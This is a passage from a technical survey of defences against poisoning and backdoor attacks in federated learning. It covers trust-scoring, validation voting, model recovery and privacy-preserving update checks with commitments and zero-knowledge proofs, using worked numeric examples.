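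Mixing worked much better in experiments than this worst-case bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 17 nodes with very different data, four of them malicious, and recorded the highest accuracy reached under each of five attacks. Mixing raised the lowest of the five accuracies from 10% to 70% for Krum and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean. With bucketing, the lowest accuracies were between 36% and 43%. But against the "A Little Is Enough" attack, mixing lowered the geometric median's accuracy from 92% to 81%. All of these results are below the 98% that plain averaging reached without attackers. Mixing also has to compare all pairs of updates, so it takes about as much computation as Krum.

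### Turning updates towards a reference direction

A newer approach changes each update instead of selecting or averaging neighbours. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, call theirs DRAG. The server keeps a reference direction *r*, which is a running average of past aggregates:

*r*(*t*) = (1 − α) × *r*(*t* − 1) + α × (previous aggregate)

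Here α is a setting between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly older aggregates lose weight. For each update *g*, the method measures how far it diverges from the reference, using the cosine similarity introduced earlier:

λ = *c* × (1 − cos(*g*, *r*))

The setting *c* lies between 0 and 1. The corrected update is a mixture of the original and a vector of the same length that points along *r*:

*v* = (1 − λ) × *g* + λ × (‖*g*‖ / ‖*r*‖) × *r*

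Suppose the reference *r* is (1, 0) and *c* is 0.5. An update of (2, 0) points the same way as *r*, so λ is 0 and the update stays the same. An update of (0, 2) is at right angles to *r*, so λ is 0.5 and the correction turns it into (1, 1). An update of (−2, 0) points the opposite way, so λ is 1 and the correction reverses it to (2, 0).

The basic version is meant for honest nodes whose data differ, and it offers little protection against attackers. Each node corrects its own update, so a malicious node can skip this step. The correction also does not shorten updates, so (−2,000, 0) would become (2,000, 0), which points in the right direction but could still wreck the model. If attackers influence the aggregates, they also gradually turn the reference.

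Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a second version, BR-DRAG, in which the server computes the reference direction from a small, checked dataset and adjusts both the direction and the length of the updates. Their convergence proof relaxes the usual limit on the share of malicious nodes because the server no longer derives the reference from the nodes' updates. But the correction also applies to honest nodes. If the update (0, 2) in the example came from a hospital with rare cases, the correction would remove half of what the hospital contributed in its own direction. How much such a hospital loses depends on whether the server's dataset includes similar cases.

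## Testing updates and the new model on trusted data

A small set of clean examples gives the server a reference that attackers cannot shift by sending more updates. In each round, the server can use this trusted data to check each update before combining them, then to test the resulting candidate model and decide whether to accept it. Nodes can also test the candidate on their own data, which helps when the server has too little trusted data.

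### FLTrust: comparing each update with the server's own

The method introduced in *FLTrust* (2020) needs only about 100 clean examples. The organisation that runs the training can produce them itself, for instance by paying people to label images. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It trains the current global model on the trusted data, as a node would. This gives the server its own update, *g*₀.
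2. It computes a trust score for each node's update *g*ᵢ, which is the cosine similarity to *g*₀, or zero if the similarity is negative: *T*ᵢ = max(0, cos(*g*ᵢ, *g*₀)).
3. It rescales every update to the length of its own: *ḡ*ᵢ = (‖*g*₀‖ / ‖*g*ᵢ‖) × *g*ᵢ.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, using the trust scores as weights: aggregate = Σ *T*ᵢ*ḡ*ᵢ / Σ *T*ᵢ.

Suppose the server's own update is (3, 4), which has length 5:

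| Node | Update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 1 | (3, 4) |
| B | (8, 6) | 0.96 | (4, 3) |
| C | (−30, −40) | 0 | (−3, −4) |
| D | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) |

The aggregate is about (3.5, 3.5). Node C's large reversed update has no effect. Neither does node D's, which is at right angles to the server's update and could come from an honest node with unusual data.

In tests with 100 nodes, 20 of them malicious, the error rate on handwritten digits was 5% without an attack and at most 6% under five attacks. A model trained only on the server's 100 examples had an error rate of 21%, so using the nodes' updates still improved accuracy. When the server skipped the rescaling, attackers who enlarged their updates raised the error rate to 94%. The server also has to leave its own update out of the average. When it included this update with a trust score of 1, an attack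 designed for FLTrust raised the error rate to 94%.

A malicious update can still get a fairly good score. If an update of length 5 has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the server's, it has a part of length 3 along the server's direction and a part of length 4 at right angles to it. The attacker can point the second part in whichever perpendicular direction does the most harm. FLTrust was tested against an attacker who knew the full system and searched for such updates. It withstood the attack with 40% malicious nodes on every dataset and with 60% on some. The paper also proves a limit on the error for any number of malicious nodes, but only for bowl-shaped losses. The limit grows roughly with √(*d*/*m*), where *d* is the number of parameters and *m* the number of trusted examples, so it guarantees little for a network with a million parameters and 100 trusted examples.

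### FedVal: measuring what each update improves

Direction is only an indirect sign of an update's quality. The server can instead apply each update to the global model and measure the loss on trusted data. An older method does this and removes a fixed number of nodes with the highest losses, which discards honest nodes if the server overestimates the number of attackers. Valadi, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *FedVal*, turn the losses into weights instead. Node *i*'s score is a sum over all classes *k*:

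*S*ᵢ = Σₖ [ max(1, (*L̄*ₖ / *L̄*)^*b*) × *a* × (*L̄*ₖ − *L*ₖᵢ) / *M*ₖ + 3*a* ]

Here *L*ₖᵢ is the loss of node *i*'s model on trusted examples of class *k*, *L̄*ₖ is the average of these losses across nodes, and *M*ₖ measures how widely they vary. *L̄* is the average loss over all classes. A node scores higher if its loss is below average, and the max term makes this difference count more in classes where the models do badly. The last term gives an average node some weight. Valadi and colleagues set *a* to 3. In each round, the server tries several values of *b* and keeps the one that gives the lowest loss on the trusted data.

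Suppose the average loss is 0.6 on one class and 0.3 overall, *b* is 3 and *M*ₖ is 0.1. The max term is then 2³ = 8. A node with the average loss of 0.6 gets 9 points for this class, a node with a loss of 0.55 gets 21, and a node with 0.65 gets −3. On a class where the average loss is no higher than the overall average, a loss 0.05 below the class average would add 1.5 points instead of 12.

This improves accuracy on rare classes as well as security. On a dataset of handwritten characters in which digits were about four times as common as letters, accuracy on lower-case letters rose from 32% with plain averaging to 53%. Training also succeeded when 80% of the nodes were malicious, because an attacking majority raises the average loss and honest nodes then score far better than average.

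Valadi and colleagues found that one trusted example per class was enough to stop a general attack on an image classifier, while stopping a backdoor took about 7.5 per class. But their backdoor consisted of labelling horses as deer, which any test with a few horses in it measures directly, so the result is little evidence about backdoors with a hidden trigger. The method may also be less safe for models that predict quantities instead of classes, because a few attackers could distort the average loss and hide smaller attacks by others.

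A model can also keep its accuracy while becoming less fair to some groups. In *GuardFed*, Li and colleagues tested an attack on a model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Some nodes swapped the group labels in their data, and others attacked the model's accuracy. Under FLTrust, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, but the gap between racial groups in the share of positive cases that the model identified grew from 10 to 20 points. GuardFed multiplies each update's FLTrust score by *e*^(−τ*F*), where *F* is this gap for the node's model and τ sets the penalty, and uses only updates that score above a threshold. This kept the gap at about 5 points.

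### When the trusted data are unrepresentative

The *FLTrust* experiments included trusted sets with too many examples of one class. The table shows error rates on datasets with ten classes, so each class makes up 10% of a balanced set, and an error rate of 90% is no better than guessing. "Worst attack" means the highest error rate under any of the five attacks.

| Share of trusted examples from one class | 10% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
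|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, no attack | 5% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 80% |
| Digits, worst attack | 6% | 8% | 13% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 18% | 18% | 21% | 90% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, worst attack | 20% | 27% | 68% | 90% | 90% |

Moderate class imbalance in the trusted data did little harm. With 80% of the trusted digits from one class, the model still had an error rate of only 11% when all nodes were honest, but an attack made it useless. An operator who tested the system only with honest nodes would probably not notice the problem.

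A category can also be missing from the trusted data. If one hospital treats a disease that the server has no examples of, FedVal cannot reward that hospital's model for recognising it, and FLTrust may give the hospital's update little weight. FedVal did well in the opposite case, when the server had examples that most nodes lacked. When two of ten image classes were missing from 70% of the nodes, FedVal learned both, while most other methods had almost no accuracy on them.

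Generating more examples only partly solves this. In the GuardFed tests, the server held 1% of the original training data and generated another 4% with a statistical model of that sample. The generated data can reproduce patterns in the sample but cannot add kinds of cases that the sample lacks. The trusted data must also be clean. FLTrust may fail if an insider tampers with the data or the operator collects them from the open internet.

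### What an accuracy test can detect

The server can test the candidate model without examining any individual update. The simplest test is to measure the model's accuracy and reject the model if accuracy has dropped, but random variation can hide small drops.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% and the server tests it on 1,000 items. The standard error of the result is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of such tests will give a result between 88.1% and 91.9%, so a real loss of one point is easy to miss. To cut the standard error to a tenth, the server would need 100 times as many items.

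Testing the old and new models on the same items, and comparing them only on those that exactly one gets right, makes small drops in accuracy easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 items, the old model alone is right on 15 and the new model alone on 5. Accuracy has fallen by one percentage point. If the models were equally good, those 20 items would split at least this unevenly only about 4% of the time. The same drop could easily be due to chance if each model had been tested on a different set of 1,000 items. This method works best when the models agree on most items, as successive versions of a global model often do.

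Testing each class separately can expose damage that barely changes overall accuracy. With ten equally common classes, a fall from 90% to 80% in one class lowers overall accuracy by one point. With 100 test items in that class, the standard error of its accuracy is 3 points, so a fall of 10 points stands out. But more tests produce more false alarms. If each class has a 5% chance of a false alarm, independent tests of ten classes will produce at least one about 40% of the time, so each class needs a stricter threshold.

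The server also has to choose which model to compare the candidate with. If it compares each model only with the previous one and allows a fall of two points, attackers could lower performance by one point per round, or 20 points in 20 rounds. A second comparison with an older checkpoint would catch this.

A backdoor may escape all of these tests. If its trigger occurs in one of 10,000 inputs, a random test set of 1,000 items has a 90% chance of containing no example of it. The server would need about 30,000 items for a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single error would hardly look suspicious. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes edge-case backdoors, which use real but rare inputs because tests are likely to miss them. For example, an attacker could teach a digit classifier to misread the handwriting in historical documents.

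### BaFFLe: letting nodes vote on the new model

A new backdoor can have side effects on ordinary inputs. Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, search for these with the varied data that nodes already hold:

1. The server sends ten randomly chosen nodes the candidate and the 21 most recently accepted models.
2. Each node runs the models on its own labelled data. For every class, it records what share of its examples belong to the class but get a different label, and what share wrongly get this class's label.
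3. It computes how these error rates change from each model to the next. With ten classes, this gives 20 numbers per change of model.
4. It uses an outlier score to compare the latest changes with earlier ones. If the score is above the average for the last few accepted models, the node votes to reject the candidate.
5. The server discards the candidate if at least *q* nodes vote to reject it, and keeps the previous model.

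Suppose the share of a node's images that the model mistakes for birds has never changed by more than 0.3 percentage points between accepted models. If it then rises by 2 points, the node will probably vote to reject the new model, even if overall accuracy has hardly changed.

The nodes examine only the new model, which they would receive anyway, so the method still works when secure aggregation hides the individual updates. But the server cannot remove just the harmful update, so it has to discard the whole round.

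Malicious nodes can vote too, so *q* must be high enough that they cannot block good models and low enough that they cannot save bad ones. If *n* nodes vote, *m* are malicious, and a share ρ of the honest ones judge correctly, then *q* has to satisfy

*m* + (1 − ρ)(*n* − *m*) < *q* ≤ ρ(*n* − *m*)

For example, if two of ten voters are malicious and two of the eight honest ones are mistaken, up to four may reject a good model and at least six will reject a bad one. The server can then set *q* to 5 or 6. But when attackers knew about the defence, as few as half of the voters noticed some backdoored models. No value of *q* would work if honest nodes were just as unreliable about good models, so the vote depends on honest nodes rarely rejecting them.

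Andreina and colleagues tested backdoors on CIFAR-10 with 100 nodes and on handwritten characters with 3,550. One attacker enlarged its update so that its backdoored model replaced the global one. With *q* = 5, the voters rejected every backdoored model, although no voter had examples of the backdoor. They also rejected 2% to 3% of the good models on CIFAR-10 and none on the handwriting data. When the server ran the same check alone on its own small dataset, it caught every attack but rejected 11% to 19% of the good CIFAR-10 models.

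The nodes need a long enough history of earlier models. With half as many, they missed every attack on the handwriting data. Each set of conditions also included at most 15 attacks, and a method that misses 18% of attacks would still catch all 15 about one time in 20.

Some attackers adjusted their backdoored models to produce normal error rates on their own data. Voting nodes missed at most 11% of these models, while the server alone missed up to 33%. An attacker can't easily tune a model to data it has never seen, and the nodes' data are more varied than the server's. But all of these attackers tried to plant the backdoor in one step. A slower attack would change the model less at each step, and each accepted model would become part of the history that nodes use to judge the next one.

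Sending the history also uses about 200 megabytes of bandwidth per voter for a 10-megabyte model, or perhaps 20 megabytes with compression. Nodes test the candidate at the start of the next round, before they train, to save an extra exchange of messages. A bad model therefore reaches up to ten nodes before the server withdraws it.

### FLShield: testing mixtures and filtering dishonest reports

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) point out in *FLShield* that attackers can exploit a defense that rejects whole models. If ten random nodes take part in each round and 10% of all nodes are malicious, about 65% of rounds will include at least one attacker. If 40% are malicious, almost every round will. A server that rejects every affected model might never finish training.

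Testing each update separately would avoid this, but a dishonest tester might reconstruct a node's private data from its update. FLShield therefore has nodes test mixtures of updates. For each update, the server builds a model whose change is 25% that update and 75% a weighted average of the others. The average gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to the one being tested, and no weight to those that point the opposite way. When Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct training images from such mixtures, the results were unrecognisable. For large networks, a version that takes less work groups similar updates and tests one average per group.

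Testers report how much each mixture lowers the loss on each class compared with the previous global model. The server averages their reports and judges each mixture by its worst class. Suppose one mixture lowers the loss on three classes by 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12, and another lowers it by 0.20 on the first two but raises it by 0.05 on the third. The second mixture has the better average, but the server ranks it lower because it raises the loss on one class. The server keeps the better half of the mixtures, takes the original updates behind them, shortens any that are too long, and averages them.

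Loss can show damage before accuracy changes. If the model's probability for the correct class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, its answer may still be right, but the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.51. When Kabir and colleagues replaced loss with accuracy, 26% of the malicious mixtures passed, compared with none when they used loss.

Dishonest testers can invent their results, so the server looks for outliers among the reports. Honest reports should be similar even when nodes hold different mixes of classes, because each result covers only one class. Kabir and colleagues designed attacks in which testers altered true results just enough to get malicious mixtures into the better half. On CIFAR-10, FLShield still removed 90% to 100% of the malicious updates. In a test without the outlier filter, it removed only 10%. The model then recognised 16% of the images from the class the attackers had mislabelled,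 compared with 83% with the filter.

In the main tests, 40% of the nodes were malicious. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. "Perfect removal" means the server knew which updates were malicious and left them out.

| Attack | Plain averaging | FLShield | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled as trucks | 42% | 5–6% | 4% |
| Backdoor with a trigger split between attackers | 66% | 2% | 3% |
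| Edge-case backdoor: one airline's planes labelled as trucks | 86% | 8–9% | 9% |

The last row shows that testing can stop a rare-input backdoor even when the test data doesn't contain its trigger. Training on the backdoor made malicious updates slightly worse at the ordinary task, which lowered their ranking. Attackers could avoid the lower ranking by including fewer backdoor examples. With four in each batch of 64, malicious mixtures reached the better half of the ranking, but the backdoor then worked only 3% of the time, even under plain averaging.

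FLShield always discards about half of the mixtures. With 40% attackers, most of the discarded mixtures are malicious, but with no attackers the server would throw away good updates in every round. The method also needs an honest majority and was designed only for classification. Unlike BaFFLe, it builds the mixtures from individual updates, so it needs extra cryptography to hide those updates from the server.

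### Returning to a checkpoint and finding the source

When a candidate fails, the server should first quarantine it by keeping it away from users and out of the next round. It should save the candidate with the test results, the list of participants and any updates it can read. It can then go back to the last accepted checkpoint and choose new nodes.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) automates this for systems that hide individual updates. Nine nodes measure the current model's loss on their own data, and the server averages the results. If the average is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores that model. It also multiplies the reputation of every node that took part in the failed round by 0.85. After a successful round, it multiplies the participants' reputations by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Nodes with low reputations are less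 likely to be chosen again.

Honest nodes that share a round with an attacker recover their reputation later, while a persistent attacker keeps losing it. After five failed rounds in a row, an attacker's reputation would be 0.85⁵, or about 0.44. In a test with 11 honest nodes and one that sent random noise, accuracy came close to the 80% achieved without an attack.

These settings have several weaknesses, however. Since 0.85 × 1.2 is more than 1, an attacker that behaves well every other time it takes part would regain its full reputation. The loss could also nearly double in three rounds without a rejection, because 1.25³ is 1.95. Since the server averages the reported losses, one node could force a rejection by reporting an enormous loss. Using the median instead would prevent this.

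If the server can read individual updates, it can find the source much faster by rebuilding the candidate model several times, leaving out one node's update at a time, and seeing which version passes the test. With ten nodes, this takes ten tests. The method works less well if several attackers took part, because removing any one of them may not be enough.

### Repairing a model after a late discovery

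Sometimes the operator identifies the attackers only after many rounds. Excluding them then protects future rounds, but the model still contains the effects of their past updates. Restoring an earlier checkpoint works only if the operator knows when the attack began. Retraining from scratch without the attackers is the most reliable fix, but every honest node has to repeat its work.

Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, have the server do most of that work. During normal training, the server stores every global model and every node's update. After it identifies the attackers, it restarts training without them and estimates what each remaining node would have sent:

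estimated update = stored update + *H* × (recovered model − stored model)

As in FLDetector, *H* describes how a node's update changes as the model changes, but here the server estimates a separate *H* for each node. When Cao and colleagues used one *H* for all nodes, the recovered model could be almost as bad as random guessing. Updates in this method are gradients. For example, a node's stored gradient might be 2.0 from when the parameter was 5.0. If the recovered parameter is now 4.0 and *H* is 0.5, the server estimates the node's current gradient as 2.0 + 0.5 × (4.0 − 5.0) = 1.5.

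Small errors in these estimates build up over many rounds, so the server requests real updates from nodes in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks too large. In one test, 40 malicious nodes had planted a backdoor that worked every time. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1%, the same as full retraining, and saved the nodes 88% of the work on average. It also worked when the detector had missed some attackers or wrongly flagged some honest nodes.

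The main drawback is storage. With 100 nodes, 10-megabyte updates and 1,000 rounds, the server has to keep about a terabyte. It also needs access to every node's update, which secure aggregation would prevent. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) limits the stored history to a fixed number of recent rounds. If the server finds an attacker in the first period of that length, it has no earlier history, so nodes have to send new updates before the server can take over.

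*FedTrident* (2026) needs less storage because the server keeps only the running sum of each node's updates. To remove an attacker, the server subtracts that node's share of the past averages. In the five-node example from the start, the attacker sent −10 in three rounds, and the parameter fell from 5.0 to 1.4. Subtracting the attacker's share of the change, −30 / 5 = −6, gives 7.4. With only the honest nodes, the parameter would have reached 8.0, because the server would have divided their updates by four instead of five. In a real network, the honest nodes would also have computed their later updates from the damaged model, and subtraction does not correct those updates.

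*Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery* (2026) criticises such numerical corrections because they often leave some of the attackers' influence behind. Its method starts from the attackers' recent updates, uses a small dataset to work out the most harmful version of them, and then removes that version from the model. *FedUP* (2025) instead prunes parts of the network and then repairs the model in a few more rounds. Both methods depend on the server having correctly identified the attackers' nodes.

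### When good models fail the test

A false rejection wastes the work of every node in the round. If the server rejects 3% of good models, it needs about 1,031 rounds to accept 1,000 of them. At 19%, the highest false rejection rate for the server-only version of BaFFLe with the same length of history, it needs about 1,235 rounds. These delays are tolerable if the rejections are random.

False alarms are more harmful when they have a common cause. Early in training, good updates change the model sharply and can look like attacks. In one experiment, Andreina and colleagues therefore waited about 500 rounds before switching on BaFFLe. The attackers had planted two backdoors by then, but on CIFAR-10 these disappeared within a round because the model was still changing so quickly. Waiting is riskier if training starts from a nearly finished model.

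A good model may also fail the test because the round included nodes with rare data. If the server always returns to the old checkpoint and tries again, it may accept a new model only when those nodes are absent. Training then continues, but the model never learns from them. To detect this, the operator can check whether the same honest nodes keep appearing in rejected rounds, and test a few quarantined models on data from those nodes.

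## Checking updates that the server is not allowed to see

Most of the defences described so far work only if the server can read each node's update. Many operators prevent this because an update can expose the node's training data, so the server has to check updates without seeing them.

### How an update can expose training data

A unit of a neural network multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant called the bias. If a node trains on a single example, the gradient for each weight is the matching input times some number, and the gradient for the bias is that same number. If the weights have gradients of 6, 0 and 10 and the bias has a gradient of 2, dividing the weight gradients by 2 gives the inputs, 3, 0 and 5, which might be pixels in a photo or values in a patient's record.

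Training on many examples mixes them together, which makes them harder to recover, but not impossible. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites several attacks that reconstructed sensitive data from nodes' gradients. Hiding individual updates reduces this leakage but does not eliminate it, because combined updates can also leak data. *SRATTA* (2023) describes an attack that uses only the aggregated models, for networks whose first layer connects every input to every unit. It recovers individual training examples and works out which of them came from the same node.

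### Masks that cancel out

Secure aggregation usually hides updates with pairwise masks. Each pair of nodes agrees on a secret random number, which one node adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose A and B share the number 3, A and C share 4, and B and C share 1:

| Node | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +3 + 4 | 11 |
| B | 7 | −3 + 1 | 5 |
| C | 1 | −4 − 1 | −4 |
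| Sum | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The server receives 11, 5 and −4 and learns only that the updates add up to 12. In a real system, the masks are much larger than the updates, and sums wrap around at a fixed limit like the hours on a clock. Every masked number is then equally likely, whatever the update was. Each pair of nodes agrees on a short secret, called a seed, and both expand it into the same long list of random numbers, so they don't have to exchange a mask for every parameter.

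If C drops out before sending its number, the server has 11 + 5 = 16 instead of 11, because C's masks of 4 and 1 are not there to cancel the others. Each node therefore splits its seeds into pieces beforehand and gives them to other nodes, which can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But if C was only slow and its −4 arrives later, the server can add 5 and read C's update. To prevent this, every node also adds a mask of its own. The other nodes help the server remove either a node's pairwise masks or its own mask, but never both.

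*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026), a recent protocol for recordings of brain activity, still uses this combination. Node *i* sends

*y*ᵢ = *z*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ − (masks shared with lower-numbered nodes) + (masks shared with higher-numbered nodes)

where *z*ᵢ is the update, rounded to whole numbers, and *b*ᵢ is the node's own mask. Sums wrap around at 2³².

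Nodes usually agree on their seeds with Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Rahmati and Rahmati point out that this exchange is vulnerable to quantum computers. Someone who records masked updates today could therefore unmask them later.

Suppose C's update is 100 instead of 1. With its mask of −5, C sends 100 − 5 = 95, the sum becomes 111, and the server cannot tell which node changed it. C would also send 95 if it used its honest update of 1 with a wrong mask of 94, so the server has to check the masks as well as the updates.

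A node could shorten its own update before masking it, but a malicious node would skip this step unless it had to prove it had complied.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a number without revealing it. One common kind uses two public values, *g* and *h*, from a mathematical system in which raising a value to a power is easy but working out the power from the result is not. To commit to a number *w*, a node picks a random *r* and publishes

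*C* = *g*^*w* × *h*^*r*

The random *r* hides *w*, and the node cannot later find a different *w* that gives the same *C*. Multiplying commitments also adds the numbers inside them. If A, B and C use their total masks from the example as *r*, the product is

*g*⁴*h*⁷ × *g*⁷*h*⁻² × *g*¹*h*⁻⁵ = *g*¹²

The masks cancel, and the server can find 12 by trying small powers of *g*.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose a node wants to prove that it knows the *r* behind a public value *R* = *h*^*r*. It picks another random number *k* and sends *K* = *h*^*k*. The server replies with a random challenge *e*, and the node answers with *t* = *r* × *e* + *k*. The server checks that

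*h*^*t* = *R*^*e* × *K*

With *r* = 5, *k* = 8 and *e* = 3, the answer is 23, and both sides equal *h*²³. The answer does not reveal *r*, because the server does not know *k*. A node that does not know *r* could prepare a correct answer to at most one challenge, and it has to send *K* before it sees the challenge. Nodes usually compute the challenge themselves from a hash of what they have sent, which saves an exchange of messages.

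Longer proofs of this type can show that a committed number lies within a range. For example, a number lies between 0 and 255 if it is the sum of eight binary digits, each multiplied by its place value (1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128). The node commits to the digits and proves that each digit *b* satisfies *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1.

### RoFL: proving that an update is small enough

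Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, combines masks, commitments and range proofs. A round works like this:

1. The server announces a limit on the size of updates. It can ask nodes to report the lengths of their updates and allow 1.5 times the median. A few false reports barely move the median, so these reports need no proof.
2. Each node trains, shortens its update if necessary and rounds every parameter to a small whole number.
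3. For each parameter *w*, the node sends *g*^*w* × *h*^*r* and *g*^*r*, where *r* is its total mask for that parameter.
4. It proves that it used the same *r* in both values and that its update is within the limit.
5. The server checks the proofs and multiplies the nodes' commitments together. The other nodes help it work out the total of all masks, as in ordinary secure aggregation. The product of the *g*^*r* values has to match this total.
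6. The server removes the total mask from the product and finds the sum of the updates.

In the example, the masks 7, −2 and −5 add up to zero, so the *g*^*r* values should multiply to *g*⁰ = 1. If C uses 89 instead of −5, the product is *g*⁹⁴ and the check fails. If C uses the correct mask but commits to 100 when the limit is 10, it cannot produce a valid proof in step 4.

The limit can apply to the update's largest entry or to its length. For the length, the node also commits to the square of every entry and proves that the squares add up to no more than the square of the limit. It must also prove that each entry is small, because the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. If that number were 101, for example, the square of 45 would become 5, the remainder when 2,025 is divided by 101, so a large entry could pass for a small one.

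These checks require a lot of computation and data transfer. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a node took 154 seconds on a powerful cloud machine and 477 seconds on a weaker one to prove that the update's largest entry was within a limit. The node sent 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as without protection. The server took about 20 seconds to check each node.

RoFL can save time by checking a random sample of entries, which the server picks only after the node has committed to all of them. If 0.5% of the entries are too large, checking about 3,700 of them will miss the violation once in 100 million attempts. Sampling cut the node's time from 154 to 9 seconds. However, if an attacker enlarges a single entry, a sample of that size has only a 1.4% chance of including it. Lycklama and colleagues consider an attack through so few entries very difficult. In *ACORN*, Bell, Gascón and colleagues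 (2023) criticise the same shortcut in another system because one or a few greatly enlarged entries can corrupt a model. Plain averaging puts no limit on such an entry, so the full check seems worthwhile wherever nodes have time to run it.

The server can identify a node whose own proof fails, but a mismatch in the masks shows only that some node cheated, so the server has to abandon the round and try again with other nodes. Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues (2021) warn in *EIFFeL* that attackers could exploit this to stop training altogether.

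### EIFFeL: nodes that check each other

EIFFeL removes bad updates instead of abandoning the round. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. To share the number 4, a node can pick a random line that passes through 4 at *x* = 0, such as 4 + 3*x*, and give the other nodes the line's heights at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 7, 10, 13, 16 and 19. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the 4, but one share alone could come from any number. To protect against more colluding nodes, EIFFeL uses curves that take more points to determine.

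Shares can be added without revealing the numbers behind them. If another node shares 7 with the line 7 − 2*x*, its first three shares are 5, 3 and 1. Each node that holds shares adds the two it has, and the sums are 12, 13 and 14. These lie on the line 11 + *x*, so the server learns that the sum is 11 but not that the updates were 4 and 7.

Extra shares also reveal false values. If the nodes return 7, 10, 99, 16 and 19, all the values except 99 lie on one line, so 99 must be wrong.

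Each node shares its update in this way, along with a proof that it satisfies a public rule. The rule can be anything that a fixed sequence of additions and multiplications can express. The node encodes the two inputs of every multiplication in polynomials *f* and *g*, and the results in a polynomial *h*. If it did all the multiplications correctly, *f* × *g* = *h* everywhere. The other nodes use their shares to test this at one random point, where a false proof has about a one in a trillion chance of passing. The server collects their results, discards the updates that failed and has the nodes add up their shares of the rest.

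This works as long as fewer than about a third of the nodes are malicious, or at most 32 of 100. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four rules against seven attacks, including a limit on an update's length and a minimum similarity between the update and a trusted direction. On the simpler image datasets, accuracy was about the same as when the server could see the updates it was checking.

Every node receives a share of every other node's update, so traffic grows with the square of the number of nodes. With 100 nodes and 1,000 parameters, a round took 2.4 seconds and each node handled 13 megabytes. With 10,000 parameters, these rose to 20.5 seconds and 132 megabytes. To reduce the time and traffic for an image network with 273,000 parameters, the nodes compressed their updates to 10,000 numbers, and accuracy fell by about 7%. Bell and colleagues estimate that 1,000 nodes with 262,000 uncompressed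 parameters would need 240 gigabytes each.

### ACORN and Armadillo: shorter proofs and fewer rounds

Bell and colleagues designed ACORN to reduce this traffic. A node makes one commitment to its whole update, which takes 32 bytes regardless of the number of parameters. The proof that every entry is in range uses sums of squares. A number *x* lies between 0 and *t* − 1 exactly when *x* × (*t* − 1 − *x*) is not negative, and in that case four times the product plus 1 can always be written as the sum of three squares.

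For example, if *t* is 16 and *x* is 5, the product is 50, and 4 × 50 + 1 = 201 = 14² + 2² + 1². If *x* is 20, the product is −100, and the result is −399, which cannot be a sum of squares. The node commits to the three square roots for every entry and proves all the equations at once. A second, looser proof shows that none of the numbers wrapped around.

The table compares the systems at the model sizes that their designers tested.

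| | RoFL | EIFFeL | ACORN, basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a node proves | Largest entry or length within a limit | Any rule built from additions and multiplications | Largest entry or length within a limit |
| If a node cheats on its masks or shares | The round may fail | The server can continue without it | The round fails |
| Parameters | 262,000 | 10,000 | 262,000 |
| Node's computing time | 154 s | 11 s | 76 s |
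| Data per node | 51 MB | 132 MB | 0.8 MB |

The RoFL figures are for a limit on the largest entry, without sampling. The computing times come from different machines. ACORN's was measured on one laptop processor core, and a phone took about three times as long. ACORN's main advantage is its low bandwidth use. When Bell and colleagues trained a model with 273,000 parameters, it used only about 1% more bandwidth than ordinary secure aggregation.

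A second version of ACORN can also exclude cheating nodes. Each pair of nodes commits to its shared mask, and if the two commitments differ, the server can detect that one of the nodes cheated. In a network of 1,000 nodes, this needs 1.4 megabytes per node when 5% may be malicious and 14 megabytes when a third may be. But *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reports that each aggregation takes 9 to 13 exchanges of messages with all the nodes, and that the server has to wait for slow phones during each exchange.

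Armadillo needs only three exchanges. Nodes encrypt their updates, the server adds up the encrypted updates, and a smaller group of nodes helps it combine the keys. The keys are much shorter than the updates, so correcting for nodes that cheat or drop out takes less work. A node does about 1.6 times as much computation as in the second version of ACORN, but the whole aggregation can be up to 8.9 times faster. These figures assume that at most 5% of nodes are malicious and at most 5% drop out.

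All these systems trust the server to run the checks properly, which it has reason to do if it wants a good model. They differ in how far they trust it with privacy. EIFFeL and the basic version of ACORN aim to keep updates secret even from a server that breaks the rules. Armadillo assumes a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can, possibly with help from malicious nodes. Ma and colleagues argue that RoFL and ACORN lack a proof of the stronger guarantee that also covers their checks on updates. Bell and colleagues say they have such a proof for the basic version of ACORN.

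### ByzSFL: proving a trust score

A limit on size says nothing about an update's direction. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ByzSFL*, have nodes prove that they calculated their own FLTrust weights correctly. This requires two servers, one that adds up encrypted updates and one that holds the key:

1. The server with the key trains on its trusted data and sends the resulting reference update to all nodes.
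2. Each node computes its trust score from the cosine similarity between its update and the reference. It rescales its update and multiplies it by the score.
3. The node encrypts the score and the weighted update and attaches a proof that it calculated both correctly.
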